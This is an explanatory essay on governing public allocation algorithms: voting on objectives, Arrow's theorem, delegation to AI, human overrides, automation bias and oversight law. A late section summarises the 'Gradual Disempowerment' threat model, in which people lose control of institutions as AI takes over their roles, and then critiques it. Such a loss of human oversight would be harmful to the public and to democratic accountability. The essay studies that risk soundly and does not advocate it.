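| People trained to win votes | 63.3% |

The learned rule mostly rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to those who put in less than about half. When endowments were unequal, the rule trained on self-interested players paid mainly the three poorer players. They should have been able to outvote the rich player, but the rich player stopped contributing and everyone was worse off.

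This was an early demonstration in a small game, and the vote did not always produce a clear winner. When the poorer players had only 2 or 4 coins each, 47.4 per cent voted for the learned rule over its closest rival, a statistical tie. Koster and colleagues say their results do not support government by AI, and they would leave elected people to decide what to implement. In a 2025 study of managing a shared resource, several of the same researchers trained a system to maximise players' total return instead of their votes. They then studied its behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand, which players liked better. In both studies the researchers chose what the system should maximise.

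### What a vote leaves open

Every player in Koster's game had money at stake and a vote. In the boiler town, most voters will never apply for a boiler, and some applicants may be children or others without the right to vote. The weights could differ depending on whether everyone votes, only applicants vote, or a random panel of residents decides.

Whoever designs the survey also decides which factors participants can consider. Freedman's participants could not give priority to parents, because the researchers had dropped dependents after the first survey. Lee's team left out the type and address of each organisation, fearing that these would suggest the race or age of its clients and bias the answers. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant that participants could not vote on whether those factors should count.

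Majorities can vote for rules that always go against the same people. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, examine this problem for rules that an agency uses repeatedly. Suppose 60 per cent of residents give age a weight of +1, so that older applicants come first, 40 per cent give it −1, and nobody gives waiting time any weight. The average weight on age is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Any positive weight puts the older applicant first, so the rule goes against the minority on every pair of applicants.

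Baharav and colleagues propose an *angular mean* instead. It treats each person's weights as an arrow and picks the direction with the smallest average squared angle to all the arrows. In this example the two groups' arrows are 180 degrees apart, and the angular mean lies 72 degrees from the majority's and 108 from the minority's. If age and waiting time are unrelated and follow similar bell curves, the share of pairs on which a group agrees with the result is

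agreement = 1 − angle / 180,

which gives the majority 60 per cent and the minority 40. The researchers prove that, under similar assumptions, the method gives every group at least its proportional share of agreement in the long run.

The result is odd in this extreme case, because an arrow at 72 degrees gives waiting time about three times the weight of age, although no resident wanted waiting time to count. Each group gets its share largely because waiting time is unrelated to what the groups disagree about. When the researchers tried several methods on real data, including Lee's, every method treated the groups proportionally because people mostly agreed. The angular mean did better than the ordinary average only after the researchers selected people who disagreed more.

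Proportional agreement also does little for very small groups. A group that makes up 2 per cent of the population is entitled to agree with 2 per cent of comparisons, which could all involve applicants far from the cut-off. A constraint, such as a rule that nobody loses priority because of an unrelated disability, protects such a group better. Koster and colleagues compare possible safeguards in their method to the legal protection of minorities. But someone has to decide which protections a majority may not vote away, and the same vote can't settle that.

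### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting method has every property one might want. Suppose a group of at least two people wants to combine their individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. Arrow set four conditions:

- The method works whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
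- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on what they think of C.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences the group always adopts.

No method meets all four. The Borda rule fails the third. Suppose three participants' models rank food pantries in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Pantry A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B receives the donation. If C is closed that day, A beats B by 3 points to 2 and receives the donation instead, even though every model still ranks A and B in the same order.

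Voting on two options at a time avoids that problem but can produce cycles, in which different majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then influence the outcome.

The theorem applies only to choices among three or more options, and only to methods that must work for every pattern of opinion, so it does not show that public decisions are meaningless or that every vote goes wrong. Majority voting works well between two options. It can also work with more. Suppose five councillors think a child's admission should count 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 times as much as an adult's, and each prefers whichever proposal is closer to their own number. A weight of 2 then beats every alternative in a majority vote. When they have to set weights for age, illness and waiting time together, usually no proposal beats all the others.

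Arrow's conditions also limit the method to the order of people's preferences. A council could instead measure how much each person gains or loses, as the sum-maximising and maximin rules do. It would then have to decide how to compare one person's gains and losses with another's, and no vote-counting formula can provide that comparison.

The theorem also gives the council no reason to let an AI decide. A system that combines residents' rankings faces the same limits as any other method. A system that ignores the residents and applies its own ranking can be perfectly consistent, but a dictator's choices can be just as consistent.

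### How much can a legislature delegate?

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo distinguishes routine decisions, such as whether a claimant meets a legal definition of disability, from choices between values, such as how to balance drug safety against patients' access to new drugs. AI could improve the routine decisions. Choices between values "require democratic legitimation that technical systems, no matter how capable, cannot supply". If an AI makes them, officials can present a contested judgment as a neutral calculation, which Caputo calls "values laundering". Caputo would instead use AI to identify who would gain and who would lose under each option, so that democratic institutions can choose.

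One objection is that legislatures have long handed such choices to unelected officials. In 1887 Congress required railway rates to be "just and reasonable" and created a commission of experts to oversee them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that the commission could not set future rates without explicit authority, which Congress granted in 1906. The commissioners still had to decide what was reasonable. According to this objection, if a legislature can give experts an aim that vague, a council can tell its software to allocate boilers fairly.

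American administrative law suggests conditions for delegating decisions. Caputo's earlier paper, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), starts from the rule that Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide an agency, and must be especially explicit about major questions. The agency then has to give its true reasons, let the public take part and answer to the courts. Caputo suggests that people could delegate limited tasks to AI on similar terms. For instance, an AI might propose the level of risk at which a company must test its systems more thoroughly, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. Some choices, such as those about the military use of autonomous AI, might have to stay with humans or under their close supervision.

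The two papers are compatible, because an AI can work out the details of an aim without choosing the aim. The dispute is over how vague the aim may be. Telling software to allocate resources "fairly" hands over more power than giving a commission the same instruction, because legislators can question commissioners, replace them and form some idea of how they will interpret it, whereas a software update can change an LLM's interpretation overnight. The council could reduce that risk by testing the model on many cases, publishing the weights its choices imply and fixing those weights before the scheme starts. But by approving the weights, the council would itself be choosing an objective that the AI had only drafted.

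### Fair procedures when people disagree

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to find the one true moral theory and build it into AI. People hold different moral beliefs, often for good reasons, and even someone who had found the true theory would be imposing it on everyone who reasonably rejected it.

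Gabriel considers several ways to find principles. People may already agree on some for different reasons, as many do on basic human rights. They could ask what they would choose without knowing their own position in society, as the patients did when they chose a rule before learning who would need the whole dose. Or they could combine their views by voting, which raises again the questions of who votes and on what. In the boiler town, the first method might establish that no baby should go without heating, but probably not whether a child should count double.

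*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* makes a similar point about criminal punishment. Societies have never agreed on the right sentence for every crime, but they have worked out who decides and how, usually through constitutions.

Choosing a procedure is also a value judgment. One person, one vote, for example, assumes that everyone's opinion counts equally. But people who disagree about how much weight an algorithm should give children can often accept the same election, especially if its rules existed before anyone knew who would gain from them. A fair procedure can still produce a bad objective. The procedure gives the losers a reason to accept the decision for now and a way to change it later, but no reason to think the decision is correct.

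### What proper adoption requires

An elected body can adopt a formula without designing it. Experts can estimate consequences, residents can propose aims and objections, and a vendor or an AI can calculate the results of each option. But the elected body needs to know what it is approving, and the public needs to be able to tell that it knew. At a minimum, the published decision needs to include four things.

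The council allocating boilers should state that its software minimises winter hospital admissions and counts a child's admission twice. If it promised only to "prioritise vulnerable residents", its analysts could choose almost any weights.

It should explain why it rejected counting everyone equally and serving the coldest homes first, and show how each alternative would have allocated the same 200 boilers. Without that comparison, councillors may not realise they had a choice.

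Suppose that giving children double weight would move 30 boilers from pensioners to families and lead to two more admissions overall (the figures are invented). Pensioners should learn this before the vote, while they can still object. Arkansas found out how many home-care recipients had lost hours only after its formula took effect. The council can describe the groups that would lose without naming any household.

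The decision should set a date for reviewing the objective. After two winters, the council would have real admissions to compare with the predictions. The decision should also say what happens if the council misses the date, because an objective that expired could stop the scheme, and one that continued automatically might never be reviewed.

The objective can also change between reviews. Caputo's 2026 paper proposes that agencies keep a file on each important AI system, recording its purpose, data, test results, changes, responsible officials and any limits the vendor places on disclosure. The agency would have to explain how it chose settings that reflect values. An update that substantially changed who gets help, or why, would need a new public process. Under that rule, the agency could install a faster sorting routine without a vote, but it would have to return to the council with a new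 model that moved 30 boilers back to pensioners.

All this takes time, and Caputo warns that layers of procedure have already made American government slow and hard to understand. The amount of procedure should therefore depend on what is at stake. For 200 boilers, a few pages and one council meeting might be enough. A formula that sets home care hours for thousands of disabled people should get much more, including independent tests and direct notice to everyone likely to lose hours.

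## When human judgement should override the system

Even an objective that a council has properly adopted will produce some results that look wrong. An officer who wants to "override" the boiler software might mean giving one household a different answer from the software's, which is an *override* in the strict sense. She might instead mean asking the council to change the target variable, a weight or a constraint, which changes the answers for everybody. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person who approves each decision as "in the loop" and a person who sets objectives and reviews overall performance as "over the loop".

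### One case or every case

An override suits a problem that is rare or that the software cannot record. A family's file may list one resident when three live in the home, or the roof may have collapsed the day after they applied. No formula can cover every such case in advance, but an officer who has seen the house can act the same afternoon.

Overrides are a poor remedy for a systematic fault. An officer may know that the man who lives far from the hospital is ill and move him up the list, but that doesn't help others like him whom she has never met. Arkansas restored Ethel Jacobs's hours but kept using the formula. Likewise, if doctors could have overridden the liver score for one 30-year-old, the five-year cap would still have applied to every other young patient.

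When the budget is fixed, an override that helps one household also takes help away from another. If the officer moves a family from place 230 into the top 200, the household at place 200 no longer gets a boiler, and the officer may never look at that household's file. Changing the weights moves households too, but the council can see all the moves together before it votes.

The officer can ask whether she would make the same exception for everyone with the same reason. If she would, and the reason is common, it belongs in the system's objective, and the council should decide on it. An officer who moves every carer up the list, for example, has changed the policy on her own authority.

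Written reasons help an agency spot this. Suppose officers override the boiler software 30 times in a winter, and 22 of their notes mention that the applicant lives far from the hospital. The analysts then have good evidence that admissions are a bad proxy. Abiri similarly argues that people should be able to get an impartial second look at a decision, and that remedies should be able to correct the rule as well as the outcome.

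### Whether people override the right cases

People who review a computer's advice can follow it despite evidence against it (*automation bias*) or reject it when it is better than their own judgment (*algorithm aversion*).

The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people read a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a negative prediction more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*.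 This is a serious problem for human review because a reviewer who corrects errors only for some groups can add bias to a system that had none.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. It ran shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not last or hold in countries without such a scandal.

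Other experiments show that how much people defer depends on the task. In one described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. More worrying for oversight, Sele and Chugunova found that human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations (cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026).

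Most such research uses artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Studies of real decisions also have conflicting results. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-welfare hotline whose software sometimes displayed a wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. It probably helped that they had information about the families that did not depend on the score.

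*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that adding a recommendation changed Kentucky judges' bail decisions even when the algorithm's prediction stayed the same. Albright, an economist, compared cases in which judges received recommendations with cases in which they did not, and found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for a mistake when they have followed the software's recommendation. An agency that wants independent judgment therefore has to consider who gets the blame when an override goes wrong.

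### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

The most detailed measurement of overrides comes from bail hearings in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

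A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than it does, and such an override is not evidence of her skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83 of every 100 defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if she had instead released the 83 with the lowest scores.

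Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers used what those released defendants did to estimate what defendants jailed by other judges would have done.

When judges could override the algorithm, misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm alone, an increase of about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all judges would have done better by tossing a coin to decide which of its decisions to override.

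The better judges seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. Their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

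Restricting overrides to the best judges would be difficult because the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify them. The stronger and weaker judges were also similar in age and experience, though the weaker ones were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. These judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so a caseworker who has spent an hour in someone's home may have more to add than they did.

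### A thousand outputs

Suppose a system gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers and 50 are wrong. Reviewers reverse 40 per cent of the wrong ones, which corrects 20 and leaves 30. They also reverse 5 per cent of the 950 right ones, which creates about 48 new errors. The number of errors rises from 50 to about 78, even though the reviewers were eight times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one.

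Let w be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reverse, and f the share of right outputs that they reverse. Review reduces the number of errors only if

f < c × w / (1 − w).

Here the limit is 0.40 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 2.1 per cent. It depends heavily on how good the system already is.

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Highest f at which review helps (c = 40%) | Errors after review if f = 5% |
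|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | about 56 |
| 50 | 2.1% | about 78 |
| 200 | 10% | 160 |

The same reviewers who improve the results of a bad system make those of a good one worse. Even reviewers who catch all 50 wrong outputs add more errors than they fix if they also reverse more than 5.3 per cent of the right ones.

Whether review is worthwhile also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If all 50 wrong answers were refusals of needed care, and all the reviewers' new errors were unnecessary approvals, review would be worthwhile for anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a wrongful approval. This argument applies better to the clinician's check on Medicare denials than to the boiler scheme, where an unnecessary approval means somebody else goes without a boiler.

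An agency could estimate c and f by mixing files with known answers into reviewers' ordinary work, some with a wrong output and some with a right one. Counting overrides is easier but much less informative. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a comparison of six welfare systems, uses how often reviewers reject recommendations to judge whether oversight is merely nominal. A rate near zero is suspicious, but an accurate system would produce it too. The reviewers in the example look diligent when they reverse about 68 outputs, but perfect reviewers would reverse 50. Angelova and colleagues likewise found that the better and worse judges in their study overrode the algorithm at similar rates.

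### Overrides that rest on a missing value

The count of 50 wrong outputs depends on a shared definition of "wrong". An output is usually counted as wrong if it misses the target variable. Suppose an officer gives priority to the severely ill woman whose house needs £27,000 of work, because the officer thinks severe illness should come first. Measured by total health gained, this decision is an error, but the officer may have predicted every health gain correctly and rejected the objective.

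Angelova and colleagues could avoid this problem because the law gives bail judges a single aim, to release most defendants while minimising misconduct. They note that their method is hard to apply to sentencing or college admissions, where decision-makers may lawfully pursue several aims. Most allocation of public resources also involves several aims. The bail results are a good reason to distrust officials' predictions, but they don't show that officials are wrong about values.

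*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models overrides of this second kind. A caseworker has one place in transitional housing to give to one of two households. The official rule gives it to the needier household, but the other might benefit more, and the agency may judge its caseworkers by how many people stay housed. The caseworker can depart from the rule only a limited number of times, because places are scarce and managers notice departures.

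With one override and two days left, she should use it on the first day only if the gain exceeds what she can expect from saving it. In the model, there is an even chance that tomorrow's needier household also benefits more, which would leave no reason to override. If the average gain on days when there is a reason is 6 points, saving the override is worth 3. When all gains lie between 5 and 7, she should use it at the first opportunity. But when 95 gains in 100 are worth 1 point and the other five are worth 100, the average is still about 6, and she should save the override if the first day's gain is small. Pokharel and colleagues prove that the scale of the gains does not change how often she overrides, because a larger scale raises today's gain and the value of waiting in the same proportion.

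The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers departed from the usual pattern most often on Mondays and early in the financial year, and these exceptions shifted towards whichever service had recent openings. The researchers had to infer the usual rule from past decisions, and they warn that staffing and intake schedules could also explain the timing. But if the timing effect is real, a household's chance of an exception depends partly on the day it arrives.

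The main weakness of leaving value judgements to individual overrides is that two officers with different views will treat the same household differently, and neither has the authority to settle the question. But an officer who thinks the system's objective omits something important may be right, and refusing to let her act could do serious harm in an urgent case. She should be allowed to override the system and required to report her reason afterwards, so that the council can adopt the value for everyone or tell her to stop.

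### What the law requires

Governments have mostly responded to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to be involved. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that the first kind encourages officials to rubber-stamp decisions, that the second relies on a skill most people lack, and that none of the third kind defines "meaningful".

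Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-known rule of the first kind. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The most important exception for public agencies is that national or EU law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. European regulators say that the article still applies if a human's involvement in the decision is only a token gesture.

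The EU's Court of Justice widened the article's reach in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling could also apply when a public agency buys scores from a vendor and nearly always follows them. Evidence of how often officials follow a score therefore now matters legally in Europe, although the court did not say how often they must follow it to meet the test.

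The EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

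These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make many existing systems comply. The Act also excludes software that only applies rules written entirely by people, so it probably would not cover a points formula like the one in the boiler example. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, applies to automated decisions of any kind.

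In the United States, no general federal statute gives people a right to a human decision. Federal agencies follow a memorandum, M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025 to replace the Biden administration's guidance. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, operator training, human oversight, and a chance for affected people to get a human review where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these practices in particular cases. The memorandum does not bind states, so it would not have covered Arkansas's formula. *FairCare Verification* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that patients and regulators in Medicaid often cannot see whether there was meaningful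 oversight.

None of these rules sets a standard for how well reviewers must distinguish wrong outputs from right ones. An agency could comply with all of them and still employ the reviewers who raised the errors from 50 to 78. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that any planned human review works, and letting them proceed only after public review and approval. This takes more work than naming a reviewer, but it addresses whether the agency should use the system at all, which a reviewer handling a single case can't decide.

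Protecting the reviewer would also help. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), writing about AI agents, warns that people without the authority or resources to supervise a system can become "liability sponges" who take the blame for others' failures.

### Decisions reserved for people

*The Non-Delegable Core* (2025), by Zeynep Engin and David Hand, argues that democratic legitimacy requires a core of decisions to stay with people, however well a machine performs. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), by Engin, Gordon and colleagues, places a decision in this core if it involves fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or a moral judgment about circumstances that nobody can fully specify in advance. A person must then take part in making the decision, and checking the output afterwards is not enough.

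The argument depends on accountability. Citizens can question an official, dismiss her or have a superior overrule her, and her authority comes from the voters through parliament and ministers. Software can record how it reached a decision but cannot be held responsible for it. Engin and colleagues add that better software makes the problem worse, because officials find it harder to second-guess a system that is nearly always right. The table of reviewers shows the same difficulty. When only 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, reviewers who catch 40 per cent of the errors introduce more errors than they correct if they reverse more than 0.4 per cent of the correct outputs.

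Engin and colleagues consider the objection that a second AI system could supervise the first, and reply that this only adds another machine that cannot be held responsible. They accept that algorithms can be more consistent and easier to inspect than officials, but argue that this improves the decision without making anyone answerable for it.

The remaining objection is that the people who write the rules have already made the decisions. Engin and colleagues answer that the core decisions are the ones that no rule written in advance can handle adequately. This is convincing for the fourth criterion, but the other three don't imply that such rules are inadequate. A decision can be irreversible even when everyone accepts the rule in advance and knows how it applies.

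If a donor liver goes to Margaret instead of Daniel, for example, the decision can't be reversed and Daniel may die, so the criteria seem to require a person to choose between them. Transplant teams can still decline an offered liver, but a formula determines who is offered it. A duty officer choosing at three in the morning might rely on impressions of who deserves to live, as the Seattle dialysis committee did. A public body that adopted the formula openly and can be made to change it seems more accountable than that officer would be.

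Traffic fines are coercive, yet few drivers would want a prosecutor to deliberate over every speed camera photograph. The chance to appeal to a person would satisfy most people, although under the strict standard an appeal comes too late. The criterion therefore needs some threshold of seriousness. Engin and colleagues leave others to work out the boundaries in particular fields.

Cutting a disabled woman's home care is a stronger case for the core. Her needs depend on her house, her family and how her condition varies, and about 60 answers on a form may miss what matters. But giving nurses back their full discretion would bring back the risk of favouritism. A reasonable compromise would let a named official depart from the formula within published limits if she gives reasons, and would require the official to see the woman before any large cut. The official would still make some mistakes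 that following the formula would have avoided. Supporters of the core should admit this, because the people harmed by those mistakes did not choose to give up accuracy for accountability.

Engin and colleagues use Australia's Robodebt scheme to warn against removing human review. The government gradually stopped having people check automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Hundreds of thousands of the debts were later found to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. Human review would probably have caught many individual mistakes. But the central fault was the method, which averaged a person's annual income as if they earned the same amount every fortnight. A reviewer who applied that method would have approved the same false debts, so someone also had to stop its use.

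### When small acts of deference add up

Following a system may be sensible in each case but dangerous as a habit. In one version of this argument, Engin and colleagues say that a welfare system can disadvantage a group through thousands of decisions that each look defensible, and that no single appeal will reveal the pattern. They therefore extend the core to such patterns and call for an institution that continuously monitors results across the population and has the power to correct them.

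*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states and economies have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and staff offices. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, institutions will have less reason to respond to human wishes, and people will have less power to make them. Agencies and companies could bring this about without any AI rebelling, simply by continuing to choose the cheaper or more accurate option under pressure from competitors who do the same. The paper argues that the eventual loss of control could be permanent, because people who lose influence over the economy would also lose influence over politics and culture.

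Caseworkers in a benefits office might start by accepting scores because they are usually right. They then get less practice at assessing people themselves, and Green cites research showing that automation can erode such skills. The office then hires fewer caseworkers. Ten years later, it may have nobody who can run the service without the software or recognize that the software's objective is outdated.

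One reply is that people can defer to a system in individual cases and still control it. Inspectors trust a weighbridge without losing power over the legal weight limit. Dutch officials lost nearly all their discretion over student grants, but parliament could still rewrite the student finance law. On this view, people keep control as long as they can change the system's objective, however often they follow its output.

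This reply is right in principle, but it assumes that the people in charge can still use that power. In the Dutch tax and child-benefit systems, even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from decades of old code. In Arkansas, a court could ban the formula, but the department could not simply go back to the nurses. Both examples support the early steps of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The Arkansas case also shows the argument's limits, since the court did intervene and the department had to adopt its rule again. A permanent loss of control would require many institutions to fail together, with courts, voters and rivals all unable to correct them. The prediction that this will happen concerns much more capable AI, and evidence from benefits offices can't confirm or refute it.

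A second reply is that keeping a worse process just to preserve human involvement also harms people. The agency would give more people the wrong answer every year to guard against a danger that might never occur.

Agencies can reduce the risk that staff lose the ability to work without the software. Caseworkers could assess a small random sample of files before seeing the scores, while applicants still receive the usual decision. This would keep caseworkers in practice and show the agency where their judgements differ from the software's. The agency could also rehearse changing a weight in the software or running the service without it for a week, so that it finds any problems while it still employs people who remember the old process.
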